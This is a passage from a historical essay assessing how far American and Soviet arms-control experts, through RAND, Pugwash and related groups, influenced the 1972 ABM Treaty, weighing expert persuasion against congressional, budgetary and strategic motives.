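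Kydd illustrates this with two cases. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the US Secretary of State, tried to convince Argentina's ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Haig was right, but he sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to say this even if it were false. Galtieri did not believe him. In 1999, during NATO's bombing campaign, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks, and Russians warned the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a ground attack seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd attributes this to Russia's sympathy for Serbia, though he notes that another scholar disputes both that Russia was sympathetic and that the threat was important.

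Kydd also explains why good mediators are rare. People who know the other side well enough to report something new have often spent years with its officials and may have come to share their views. An arms-control expert with many friends in the rival's capital has the same problem.

This result is about resolve, meaning whether a rival will fight. Arms control also depends on whether a rival will cooperate if others do. On that question, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006) finds instead that mediators are ineffective at building trust if they are biased towards one side or care only about promoting cooperation. In a single round, mediators with no intrinsic commitment to honesty can be credible only if they care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it and do not stand to lose too much from conflict.

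Experts may do better than this, because many of them value honesty and most will have to face the same officials again. Those officials may never again listen to an adviser who vouched for a rival that then cheated. But experts also need their own evidence for what they report. In his earlier article, Kydd points out that a government with a reason to bluff its opponent has the same reason to bluff a mediator whom the opponent trusts. An expert who repeats what the rival's scientists told him adds little to what their government could have said directly. He adds more if he has watched those scientists argue the point against their own colleagues.

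### How far an expert's word should move belief

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. A government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival sincerely wants limits. It can consult two experts, each of whom vouches for the rival 90 per cent of the time when it is sincere. When the rival is not sincere, the first expert, who is keen on agreement, still vouches for it 80 per cent of the time, while the second, who is more discriminating, does so only 20 per cent of the time.

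If the first expert vouches, the chance that the rival is sincere becomes

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 ÷ 0.83, or about 0.33.

If the second expert vouches, it becomes

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 ÷ 0.41, or about 0.66.

Both experts recognise a sincere rival equally often, so the whole gap comes from how often they are wrong about an insincere one. The first expert would be more informative if she refused to vouch than if she vouched, since her refusal would lower the chance that the rival is sincere to about 0.18. If the second refused, it would fall to about 0.05.

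In the earlier game about missile defences, a government that had come to prefer joint restraint needed at least an even chance that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. After hearing from the first expert, it should still build, even if every sincere rival would hold back. After hearing from the second, it should hold back if it thinks a sincere rival would do so at least 76 per cent of the time. The expert's track record with insincere rivals can therefore decide whether her advice has any effect, though in practice nobody has enough past cases to work out such percentages.

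### Four questions for every case

1. **Was there a prior shared belief?** The experts should have agreed on a causal claim before the government acted on it, and in sources that they did not write afterwards to explain their success. Regular meetings and a common wish for peace are not enough.

2. **Is there a traceable route?** There should be named people, documents or meetings that connect the experts to officials who could decide. For ideas that crossed between rivals, the route has to continue inside the second country as well.

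3. **Did someone change their mind?** An official, or the group in charge, should have held a different view earlier. If new leaders simply replaced the old ones, the experts may have influenced who won the argument without persuading anyone who lost it.

4. **Is there a result that interests alone do not explain?** It may be a treaty, a particular term in one, or a decision not to build something. If cost, military weakness or pressure from allies would have led the government to the same choice, a case can pass the first three tests and still fail this one.

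## The ABM Treaty in Washington, 1957 to 1972

The American community Adler describes began as two groups that disagreed about why nations fight. The strategists, many of them at or around RAND, mostly thought conflict came from clashing national interests. Many of the scientists who advised the government thought the weapons themselves were a serious cause of tension. According to *The emergence of cooperation*, the groups converged because they agreed on the short-term case for arms control, and few people in either group rejected the other's recommendations.

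Both groups worried about surprise attack. In the late 1950s American bombers stood on fairly few bases, where a Soviet strike might destroy them. Schelling explained why this was dangerous even if neither country wanted a war. A government that thinks its rival might strike first has a reason to strike before it does. The rival can see this, so it has a reason to strike sooner still. In that situation, a blip on a radar screen might be enough to start a war. Missiles in hardened silos or on submarines remove much of the pressure to strike first, because a government that can retaliate after an attack doesn't need to hurry.

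In November 1958 experts from ten countries met in Geneva for the Surprise Attack Conference. William Foster, a former deputy secretary of defence, led an American delegation that included Wiesner, the chemist George Kistiakowsky and Wohlstetter. The Western experts wanted to discuss inspection but the Soviet side wanted to discuss wider political and military questions, and they went home in December without an agreement. The Americans gained more from working with each other than from the negotiations, because the conference made their scientists and strategists work on the same problem.

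In 1960, during the stage Adler calls innovation, the journal *Daedalus* published a special issue on arms control, guest-edited by the mathematician Donald Brennan. Its contributors included Schelling and Wiesner, but also the strategist Herman Kahn and the physicist Edward Teller, who later supported missile defences. Scientists and social scientists also met regularly to argue at a joint Harvard–MIT faculty seminar. In 1961 Schelling and Morton Halperin, a young political scientist, published *Strategy and Arms Control*, which treated military cooperation with an enemy as a normal part of defence policy.

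President Kennedy brought several of these people into government in 1961. Wiesner became his science adviser, Foster ran the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and Henry Rowen of RAND went to the Pentagon. Kennedy also sped up the building of Polaris missile submarines, which fit the theory because they were hard to find. But he had campaigned on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, so he would probably have bought more submarines anyway.

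The hotline is a small example of an expert idea that governments adopted only after a crisis. Schelling and others wanted a fast, direct link between the two leaders, and American negotiators proposed better emergency communications in the spring of 1962. That October, during the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had to exchange urgent messages through channels that could take hours. The two governments agreed to install a teleprinter line in June 1963. The experts already had a proposal, but the crisis had made the need so obvious that the two leaders might have thought of it themselves.

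### McNamara's conversion and Johnson's caution

Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense under Kennedy and Johnson, is the best example of an official whose views changed. In June 1962 he said publicly that in a nuclear war the United States should aim at the enemy's forces and try to spare its cities. He later moved to "assured destruction", a doctrine that measured the American deterrent by the damage it could do after a Soviet first strike. He also came to oppose a large missile defence, because he thought the Soviet Union could offset it by adding warheads. In January 1967 he brought current and former science advisers to the White House, where they advised Johnson not to build a defence against Soviet missiles.

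Johnson approved a smaller system called Sentinel, a thin missile defence directed at China. McNamara announced it in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, after setting out much of the arms controllers' case against missile defence.

*The Double Game* (Cameron 2018) argues that Kennedy and Johnson kept the ABM programme going because they feared the domestic consequences of abandoning it and the doctrine of American superiority on which it rested. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) traces the idea of an ABM treaty to the same difficulty. Johnson was paying for the Vietnam War and his social programmes, and he did not want an expensive race in missile defences. But he thought conservatives would punish him if he limited the American system on his own. A treaty would save the money and bind the Soviet Union too.

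So Johnson could have wanted a treaty without accepting any theory of deterrence. McNamara gave him another reason, arguing that limits on defences would support assured destruction and help persuade Moscow that more arms racing was futile.

By 1968 Halperin was a Pentagon official and led the drafting of a position for talks with Moscow. This is good evidence that the experts' ideas reached policy, since he had written the theory he was now turning into a negotiating agenda. He also had to satisfy the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The resulting proposal limited missile launchers and defences but did not ban MIRVs, sets of warheads that one missile can send to separate targets. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the talks, and Johnson left office before they began.

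### The fight in Congress

Until 1968 most of this argument took place inside the executive branch. That March the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin explained in *Scientific American* how decoys and other fairly cheap measures could defeat a missile defence. The Army then began choosing Sentinel sites near cities such as Boston and Chicago. Residents did not want nuclear-armed interceptors nearby, and local scientists helped them organise. Opponents in the Senate tried and failed to delay the system in 1968.

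Richard Nixon had promised voters a missile defence. In March 1969 his Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen major sites that would give American cities and nuclear forces limited protection. Prominent scientists testified against it. Maurer recounts that in August the Senate split 50–50 on money for the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in Safeguard's favour.

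The arms controllers had lost by one vote. Adler still counts the fight as a victory for them, because they had helped to build public support for arms control and persuade Congress of its value. Maurer's account of the Pentagon's deliberations is better evidence for this than the vote. By the autumn Laird and his deputy, David Packard, had concluded that Congress would not pay for all 12 sites in the near future, and they began to favour a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the two sites Congress had authorised. By April 1970, eight months after winning the vote, Safeguard's supporters had given up most of the system, at least for the time being. That month the United States proposed one or two sites for each country, and the Soviet negotiators accepted low limits in principle.

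It is harder to say which of the experts' arguments had this effect. The critics claimed that Safeguard would not work and that it would provoke the Soviet Union into building more missiles. These claims seem to conflict, since Moscow need not respond to a useless defence, but the arms controllers answered that military planners prepare for the worst. Soviet planners would have to assume that the interceptors might work, and they would order more missiles years before anyone knew. The claims are therefore consistent, but a senator who accepted only the first had enough reason to vote against Safeguard.

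*What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) reports that critics attacked the ABM system as expensive and technically infeasible. Much of the technical criticism came from scientists, so they may have influenced senators who had no interest in their theory of deterrence.

The Senate debate of 1970 suggests that cost was not the only concern, because it indicated that Congress might pay for more sites if they defended only missile fields in the Midwest. That preference fits the arms controllers' theory that protecting missiles helps deterrence while protecting cities weakens it. It also fits a simpler engineering argument, because a hardened silo is easier to defend than a city.

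### Experts for missile defence

Some of the best-known strategists supported Safeguard. Wohlstetter's work at RAND had helped found the theory of stable deterrence, but in 1969 he argued that the United States needed to defend its roughly 1,000 silo-based Minuteman missiles. George Rathjens, an MIT analyst who opposed Safeguard, had calculated that about 25 per cent of them, or roughly 250, would survive a heavy Soviet attack. Wohlstetter put the figure at about 5 per cent, or roughly 50.

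The two men made different assumptions about how much blast a silo could withstand, and about whether the Soviet Union could quickly fire replacements for missiles that failed. In 1971 a committee of the Operations Research Society of America, a professional body for this kind of analysis, mostly sided with Wohlstetter on the calculations. Safeguard's opponents thought the committee had missed the larger point, which was that American submarines could retaliate even if every silo were destroyed.

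This dispute complicates Adler's argument. Wohlstetter and Rathjens both cared about whether a retaliatory force would survive, and both used calculation to find out. They had much the same causal beliefs and tests of validity, but they wanted opposite policies. They could not decide from the theory alone whether to build a defence for missile silos. They also needed numbers and a judgement of how much the other retaliatory forces mattered.

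Other supporters of missile defence disagreed with the theory itself. Kahn thought the United States should be able to limit the damage if deterrence failed, and Teller also wanted active defences. Brennan, who had edited the *Daedalus* issue, came to believe that a country should protect its own people instead of relying on a threat to kill the other side's. He popularised the acronym MAD, for mutual assured destruction, to ridicule the policy. Maurer places him among the writers who explored how arms control could limit Soviet military advantage.

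Brennan's change of sides makes it harder to dismiss the advocates of defence as not having understood the arms controllers. It also fits Haas's expectation that when experts are divided, governments tend to settle the dispute on political grounds.

### What Nixon wanted

Adler accepts that Nixon had political motives that did not come from the experts, and Cameron describes several. Nixon wanted money for missile defence partly to have something to trade for a halt to the Soviet build-up of offensive missiles. He also hoped at first that the prospect of talks would lead Moscow to put pressure on North Vietnam. His position weakened as opposition to the Vietnam War grew into a wider revolt against military spending. If he could not get new weapons through Congress, he needed an agreement to limit Soviet weapons.

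By late 1970 the talks had stalled, and Nixon had little to report on Vietnam or his approach to China. Cameron argues that the White House sped up the arms negotiations because it needed a success somewhere. On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced that they would work towards a treaty on missile defences, along with "certain measures" on offensive weapons.

Nixon signed the agreements in Moscow in May 1972. He then used the arms controllers' language to tell Congress that the agreements limited a "wasteful and dangerous" arms race and reduced the causes of fear. But he had not been converted to the arms controllers' theory. In private he shared many of his conservative critics' doubts and thought he had got the best deal available.

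Johnson wanted to avoid a race in missile defences but approved a missile defence system, and Nixon wanted such a system but agreed by treaty to give up most of it. Cameron's explanation, that both were responding to Congress and the public, explains these decisions better than any account in which experts persuaded the presidents. It also explains the timing, since the arms controllers had been making their case for a decade when congressional opinion changed abruptly in 1969, during an unpopular war.

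The war probably explains why senators were ready to defy a president over a weapon, but they could have chosen many other weapons to oppose. They chose missile defence partly because Sentinel's sites near cities made it easy to oppose, and partly because the scientists had prepared a detailed case against it.

### Arms control for advantage

Maurer doubts that the American government ever settled on one purpose for the treaty. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, Foster's successor at the arms control agency, accepted the case for stability and wanted to ban missile defences. Laird and Packard thought the United States was ahead in the electronics and computing that such defences required, and wanted to use that lead. National Security Adviser Henry Kissinger took a position between the two. In May 1969 he told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and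 a U.S. edge at best".

The Pentagon's later conduct supports Maurer's reading. When the Senate seemed willing to fund more sites, Laird and Packard regretted the equal limits they had supported. In 1971 the Defense Department began asking for four American sites to one Soviet site, and American negotiators spent most of a year retreating from this demand. Laird and Packard then proposed placing thousands of short-range interceptors beside American silos while the Soviet Union kept only its defence around Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger refused because they thought the Soviets would accept only equal limits. The treaty allowed each country two sites, which the two governments later cut to one.

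Maurer's later book, *Competitive Arms Control*, extends this argument to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) as a whole. He argues that a central purpose for American leaders was to move nuclear competition into areas where the United States had an advantage. Green (2020), in *The Revolution that Failed*, takes a similar view and calls the talks "notionally cooperative". On his account, American leaders doubted that nuclear stalemate would last. They thought the Soviet Union was better at producing weapons in large numbers and the United States was better at technology, so they tried to cap numbers while continuing to improve accuracy and submarine hunting.

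Green's explanation fits the limits on offensive missiles better than the limits on defences. If American leaders wanted to compete in technology, they had reason to leave missile defence unrestricted, because it was one of the areas where Laird and Packard most expected to win. They accepted limits there because Congress would not pay. Green's theory allows for this, since it includes domestic constraints on what a state can build. But if Congress's refusal mattered so much, the explanation must also include the public argument about missile defence, in which the experts were prominent.

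Scholars also dispute how much strategy lay behind the American pursuit of advantage. Charles Glaser, in Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues' *Roundtable XXIII-11* (2021) on Green's book, points out that officials often praised accurate weapons but rarely linked them to limiting the damage from a Soviet reply. He also thinks Green underestimates the influence of the armed forces. Green replies that in thousands of declassified documents he found relatively little sign of military pressure and repeatedly saw civilian leaders making the decisions. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, praises the archival research but says Green attacks a straw-man version of the theory he rejects.

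### Were the experts independent?

Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science, challenges the arms controllers' account of themselves in his book *Strange Stability*. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he says that American strategists talked about protecting retaliatory weapons before they talked about strategic stability, so they did not derive the policy from the theory. He found that they used the idea of stability flexibly and sometimes inconsistently, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons.

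Wilson thinks these reasons had much to do with the scientists' employers. The scientists represented powerful national security institutions, including weapons contractors, and he says they always argued for more research and development. *Strange Stability* (Matias 2026), an account of the book, quotes Wilson's phrase for the arrangement, the "doctrine of development without deployment". Under it, a scientist could oppose building a missile defence and still be paid to work on one. Wilson also notes that the experts called disarmament destabilising, because the first country to rearm would have a large advantage, and that this argument suited the laboratories.

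The argument about rearmament is a serious one, and the fact that weapons laboratories liked it does not make it wrong. But Wilson's evidence weakens the idea that the community reached its conclusions first and then took them to the government. Haas distinguished epistemic communities from interest groups partly by asking whether members would drop a policy if the evidence went against it. That is hard to judge when the same people advise on weapons and help to develop them.

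The treaty partly fits Wilson's description. It let both countries test missile defences within limits, and it allowed research on more exotic kinds but not testing. According to Maurer, however, these permissions were concessions to Laird, Packard and their allies. The officials who argued from stability wanted a complete ban on missile defences, partly because it would also have stopped the testing of components and so made cheating easier to detect. In this case, they were asking for less development. But they were government officials, and Wilson's claim may be truer of scientists who depended on contracts.

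### How much the experts changed

The theory of stable deterrence counted against MIRVs as clearly as it did against missile defences. Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for every missile it destroys. If each carries three, the attacker could in principle destroy all 100 with 34 of its own and keep 66 in reserve. Many arms controllers wanted to ban MIRVs for this reason, but the 1972 agreements left both countries free to deploy them.

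If expert reasoning had decided American policy, missile defences and MIRVs should have been treated more alike. Glaser cites a report that Kissinger chose early on to seek limits on missile defences but not on MIRVs, because of what was politically possible and because the Pentagon strongly opposed a MIRV ban. Smith, who led the American negotiators, recalled that the armed forces of both countries wanted no limits on MIRVs. Politics may not be the only reason for the difference, since a MIRV ban would also have been harder to verify. Still, the experts got much of what they wanted on missile defences, whose deployment Congress had already put in doubt, but failed on MIRVs, where the military was united against them.

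The evidence therefore suggests that Nixon did not make his decision because experts persuaded him. Experts changed McNamara's thinking, or at least supplied the theory he adopted, and they helped create the opposition in Congress that forced Nixon's decision. That opposition also depended on the Vietnam War, cost and the residents of a few suburbs. The experts mainly gave Nixon a public justification.

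The arms-control experts had more influence on the form of the policy. Concern about cost could have led the United States simply to cancel Safeguard, and Johnson's fear of conservatives could explain why it also wanted to bind the Soviet Union. But neither explains very well why the treaty on defences had no expiry date, while the agreement on offensive missiles lasted only five years. A permanent limit makes sense if defences are dangerous by nature, as Smith and Rogers believed. Laird and Packard thought American technology would improve and politics might change, and officials on their side insisted on a clause that let either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake.

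## The ABM Treaty in Moscow, 1958 to 1972

The treaty Nixon signed also committed the Soviet Union to a permanent limit on missile defences, which its prime minister had rejected five years earlier. For much of the 1960s Soviet leaders thought such defences were obviously good, because they protected people. In March 1961 Soviet engineers became the first to destroy a ballistic missile's warhead in flight, and the next year Khrushchev boasted that they could hit a fly in space.

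The American term "arms control" also translated poorly into Russian. The Russian word *kontrol* means inspection or checking, so the phrase suggested inspecting weapons without getting rid of them. Soviet officials, whose declared aim was general and complete disarmament, regarded that as spying. Schelling attended a Pugwash meeting in 1960 and, according to *The emergence of cooperation*, recalled that he was nearly expelled for discussing arms control.

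In 1962 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, moved slightly towards the American view. He proposed at the United Nations that the two countries keep a small nuclear deterrent during part of the disarmament process. Pugwash (1964) claimed in its newsletter that there was "little doubt" its conferences had inspired him, but one of the two discussions it mentioned took place in 1963, after his proposal. Gromyko also wanted both countries to keep some anti-missile missiles, so he had accepted deterrence without accepting that defences undermine it.

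### The exchange of 1964

At the Pugwash conference in India in January 1964, Jack Ruina, an American engineer who had run the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union limit their missile defences. The head of the Soviet delegation suspected a translation error.

Ruina had written a paper on the subject with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. According to Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics*, American scientists argued that year, as Safeguard's critics later did in Washington, that defences would not work and would stimulate an arms race. A Soviet listener, like a senator, could accept the first claim without accepting the second.

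Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* examines what happened next, relying largely on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*. Sources differ on what the head of the Soviet delegation thought, but he seems to have been deeply sceptical in January and more sympathetic later that year. Two Americans who met him before and after the change attributed it to informal meetings in between.

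Many of these conversations took place in smaller groups. *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig 1996) traces a joint American and Soviet study group on arms control to a suggestion made at the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led the American side from 1962 until the project ended in 1975, although Adler dates its first meetings to 1965. Kubbig thinks scientists needed a smaller forum than Pugwash to have much effect on policy.

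Rani gives several reasons why meetings were more persuasive to Soviet scientists than the American articles available to them in journals. The articles mostly discussed American interests, but in person the Americans could explain why limits would also be good for the Soviet Union. They could also try again when their first attempt failed, and the Soviet scientists came to believe the Americans were sincere.

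The Soviet scientists could not speak freely. Their government influenced who could attend, watched the delegation and hoped to use Pugwash to promote its foreign policy. Rani cites the historian Fabian Lüscher's work on the early conferences, which describes how delegates might lose their places if they departed too openly from the official line, but Western scientists would stop taking them seriously if they only repeated it. An American who heard a Soviet colleague agree with him therefore could not be sure whether the man had changed his mind, was being polite or was following instructions.

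Some Soviet participants disagreed. Nikolai Talensky, a retired general who had attended Pugwash conferences, argued for missile defences in a Moscow journal in October 1964, saying that a country with a good defence would not have to depend on its opponent's goodwill. This was a reasonable objection, and Brennan later made a similar one in Washington.

### Glassboro and the change of 1968

In June 1967 Johnson met Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet prime minister, in Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara explained why defences would lead to more missiles and asked for talks on limiting them. Kosygin refused, saying that defensive weapons saved lives. He objected that McNamara was treating a moral question as a commercial one by arguing that missiles were cheaper than interceptors.

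American scientists had by then been making their case to Soviet colleagues for more than three years. If those colleagues had passed it on, it had not convinced Kosygin. He may also have had a practical reason. The United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles in 1967 and the Soviet Union had roughly half as many, so a limit on defences alone would have restricted the Soviet Union where it was ahead and left the Americans with their lead in missiles. Kosygin wanted any talks to cover offensive weapons too.

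The Soviet experts continued to disagree. Rani reports that at a 1967 Pugwash conference a leading Soviet scientist favoured limiting missile defences while a Soviet military official opposed it, and that the disagreement attracted political leaders' attention. That December, Soviet government officials attended a meeting of Doty's group. In June 1968, Gromyko announced that Moscow was ready to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive weapons.

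By the end of 1970 the two governments had almost exchanged positions. Soviet negotiators wanted a treaty on defences alone, an idea Kosygin had rejected at Glassboro, and the Americans insisted that it also cover offensive missiles.

### What the participants remembered

The claim that scientists caused this change rests heavily on participants' memories. According to Physics Today, Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet nuclear fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, helped persuade the Soviet government.

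Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who helped found Pugwash and long ran it, also called Millionshchikov a very powerful figure in Russian Peace and Democracy's interview *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*. He said the Academy was partly responsible for military work. That would have given its scientists a way to reach the leadership. But Rotblat gave the year of Millionshchikov's death as 1982 instead of 1973.

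Gell-Mann also misremembers a date. In *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems*, he recalls that some colleagues spoke to fairly high officials, that the idea caught on a little in both governments and that McNamara took it up with Kosygin at Glassboro. He puts the Glassboro meeting in 1965, the year after the scientists' talks, instead of 1967. His version suggests that the idea passed quickly from the scientists to the two governments, but more than three years separated the talks from the meeting, and other things could have changed the governments' minds in that time.

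Neither man had any obvious reason to get a date wrong, and both may be right about the main point. But the case for influence depends on the order of events, which they misremember. The recollections are also less independent than they look. In *The impact of Pugwash*, Spencer was repeating what Rotblat said when she raised the two Soviet scientists' influence with Ruth Adams, who had known many of the Russians at Pugwash.

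In September 1972, four months after the signing, the Soviet scientist Millionshchikov prepared a memorandum for the Academy's leaders on the first 15 years of Pugwash. He listed the ABM Treaty among the agreements that had resulted from Pugwash proposals. The memorandum is better evidence than a recollection from the 1990s because he wrote it at the time. But he had helped to lead Pugwash, and he credited it with nearly every major arms agreement of the period, including the first SALT agreement and the treaties on nuclear tests, non-proliferation, the seabed and biological weapons.

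### Soviet articles and documents

Soviet writers began to repeat American arguments about missile defence in the 1960s. Their articles show that the ideas had reached Moscow, but they are weaker evidence that anyone believed those ideas, because the state censored the press and an author might describe an American theory just to explain American policy. The Soviet government used the argument about stability in public and in private talks with the Americans, but Rani thinks it may have done so to show that it was willing to negotiate.

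In July 1967, a month after the Glassboro summit, Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to Mikhail Suslov, a senior party leader, and urged the government to accept a moratorium on missile defences. He also asked to publish an article on the subject, but Suslov refused. Sakharov had no reason to flatter the Americans in a private letter, so he almost certainly believed what he wrote.

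Sakharov was not part of Pugwash, but his 1968 essay drew on Bethe and Garwin's article about ways to defeat a missile defence, which suggests that the argument could reach Moscow in print, without any meetings. According to Rani, Evangelista thinks the Soviet scientists who came to the American view on their own were unusually independent people. That seems fair, and their independence would also explain why they had less influence than men like Millionshchikov.

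Historians have found very little on what advisers told Soviet leaders. Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) lists the private nature of the conferences and the organisation's complex structure among the difficulties of studying Pugwash. Recent work covers more countries but has not solved this problem. Kraft (2018) introduced a set of studies that deliberately looked beyond the two superpowers, to Austria, China, Czechoslovakia, Japan, Britain and West Germany. Kraft and Sachse's history of the early conferences cites Nobel Peace Prize attention in the 1960s as a sign of success, but this is evidence of how outsiders regarded Pugwash and doesn't show what Brezhnev thought of it.

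*The Big Five* (Savel'yev and Detinov, 1995) is an account of the negotiations by two Soviet insiders, who relied mainly on their own experience of Soviet decision-making between 1969 and 1991. The "Big Five" was a Politburo commission that supervised the talks and brought together the party's Central Committee, the defence and foreign ministries, the KGB and the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons production. The commission dates from 1969, so neither man's experience of it covers the crucial months between Kosygin's refusal and Gromyko's announcement.

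The Academy of Sciences was not one of the five bodies, so its scientists depended largely on their personal standing. This kind of domestic structure (the way a state's institutions admit or exclude outside advice) kept most experts out but gave the few who got in great influence. A Soviet scientist might need to persuade only a handful of men, while American scientists had to win over senators and the public.

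### What Soviet planners said later

The best evidence about such a scientist comes from *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985*, a study that the contractor BDM completed for the Pentagon in 1995. Its researchers interviewed former Soviet officers, analysts and weapons designers. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published and summarised the study in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

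According to its sources, Brezhnev came to rely heavily on Mstislav Keldysh for guidance on strategic policy. Keldysh was president of the Academy and Millionshchikov's direct superior. He opposed large investments in missile defence and supported arms control and missiles better able to survive an attack. All three positions fit the American theory, but Keldysh, a mathematician who had worked on rockets, could have reached them without any help from Pugwash.

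The interviews leave little doubt that Soviet leaders accepted deterrence. A Defence Ministry study in 1968 concluded that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. At an exercise in 1972, officers told the leadership that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of industry. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button, and wanted to be sure it was only an exercise. These reports support Weber's view that vulnerability itself made the superpowers cautious, since Brezhnev did not need Schelling's theories to understand that nuclear war would be terrible.

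But Soviet planners did not believe the nuclear balance was stable. Almost all of those interviewed said they had thought the United States was preparing a first strike. They saw in satellite photographs that American missile silos were close together and had fairly little protection, and concluded that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for use at the start of a war.

An American strategist would have recognised this reasoning, because it relies on the same causal belief as stable deterrence, that a vulnerable weapon is useful mainly to the side that fires first. Soviet planners applied this belief to the United States and became more afraid. The two sides agreed on how weapons affect behaviour but still saw the situation differently.

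It also did not make them change their own forces very much. They understood why Washington thought their large land-based missiles were destabilising, but kept building them because they were cheaper and because Soviet geography made it harder to deploy submarines. Many of the interviewees also said that the defence industry produced more weapons than the armed forces had asked for. If they were right, limits on American defences would have done little to slow Soviet missile production, and the theory that persuaded McNamara was partly wrong about the Soviet Union.

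These interviews also have weaknesses. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995) compared former Soviet officials' accounts with declassified American intelligence estimates. Hines directed the BDM study but left the company before the report was finished, and Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored it, was not persuaded by its account of the defence industry. The researchers accepted that memories fade and that people choose what to recall, but argued that interviews can explain why leaders made a decision, which written records rarely do. A memorandum from 1967 or 1968 would still make the interviews more convincing as evidence about Keldysh's advice.

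### Other reasons for signing

By the late 1960s Soviet leaders had several reasons, unrelated to stability, to accept a limit on missile defences. One was that their own defences were not very good. The system around Moscow had few interceptors, and US planners knew of countermeasures that would let American warheads evade it. Even so, the US Air Force's Strategic Air Command assigned about 10 per cent of its intercontinental missiles to attack Soviet missile defences, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017).

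As the arms controllers had predicted, a doubtful defence had attracted more weapons. A Soviet leader who knew this might have concluded that defending Moscow made it a bigger target. But he could also have simply decided that the system was a waste of money. The treaty let him keep the existing defence around the capital, so he gave up little by signing it.

Rani thinks two explanations are about equally likely. In the first, technical advisers had convinced the leaders that effective defences were not feasible, and the leaders wanted some kind of arms agreement. In the second, which Evangelista favours, many people in Moscow were still optimistic about the technology, and the leaders needed the American argument about stability to give it up. If Rani is right, there is a roughly even chance that this argument was necessary. It is more likely that scientists mattered, because even in the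 first explanation someone had to tell the leaders that the interceptors would not work, and American scientists had been telling Soviet scientists this since 1964.

Cost is a less convincing explanation. Missile defences were already expensive in 1967, when Kosygin dismissed McNamara's argument about relative costs, and the leadership kept spending huge sums on offensive missiles. It may have preferred to spend the money on those, which would explain a decision to stop building interceptors but not the wish for a treaty.

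Numerical parity explains the timing better. The Soviet Union roughly caught up with the United States in land-based intercontinental missiles around 1969. Its leaders could then negotiate without making their inferiority permanent, and an agreement between equals would give them the status they wanted. Rani notes that Evangelista and Kaufman both think the desire for an arms-control success strongly influenced Brezhnev and Kosygin. But parity does not explain why they would seek that success in a limit on defences, particularly once Soviet negotiators wanted to leave offensive missiles out.

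Fear of American technology explains that preference. Johnson's Sentinel system made an American missile defence a real possibility in September 1967, three months after Glassboro. The Senate voted for it in June 1968, and Gromyko made his announcement three days later. Supporters of missile defence said that building the system had led Moscow to negotiate. The vote itself was probably not the cause, since governments seldom make such a decision in three days, but Soviet leaders had been watching the programme for much longer.

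This last explanation is hard to separate from the arms controllers' theory. A Soviet planner who feared that interceptors would tempt the United States to strike first was making their argument, but only about American defences. He might still have wanted a Soviet defence. To share their theory, he would have had to accept that his own country's defences were dangerous too.

No one has produced a document in which Brezhnev or Kosygin says this. Keldysh may have believed it, and Sakharov clearly argued for restraint on both sides. The evidence shows only that the leaders who made the decision disliked American defences and increasingly doubted their own.

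### Did the two governments share a theory?

Kubbig describes Pugwash and Doty's group as an epistemic community and credits them with radically changing the Soviet leadership's position, leading it to adopt an approach to arms control that had been quite alien to the Soviet Union. He thus agrees with Adler that the ideas began on the American side. Rani also agrees about their origin, finding no sign that the conferences themselves produced the argument against missile defences.

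The claim is strongest for a small number of Soviet scientists, some of whom seem to have changed their minds, and it is plausible for Keldysh. It goes too far as a description of the Soviet government, because Soviet leaders could accept limits on defences without believing that mutual vulnerability made them safe, and their planners apparently did not believe it.

The later history of arms talks is also evidence against a shared theory. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) examines the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), in which the two governments negotiated cuts in offensive weapons in the 1980s and early 1990s. Both used the term "strategic stability" to justify what they wanted but disagreed considerably about what it required. The 1991 treaty followed the American conception, which *Negotiating Primacy* attributes to an American victory rather than to agreement between the two sides.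 If the two sides had agreed on a theory in 1972, either they no longer agreed on it by the time of START or their agreement had never covered much beyond defences.

The American government also built multiple-warhead missiles that the theory condemned, and many of its officials wanted arms control for the advantage it might bring. If such inconsistency proves that Moscow did not share the theory, it proves much the same about Washington. One could fairly object that this standard is too high, but the objection does not make the strong claim true. It suggests that neither government fully held the theory that some of its experts did.

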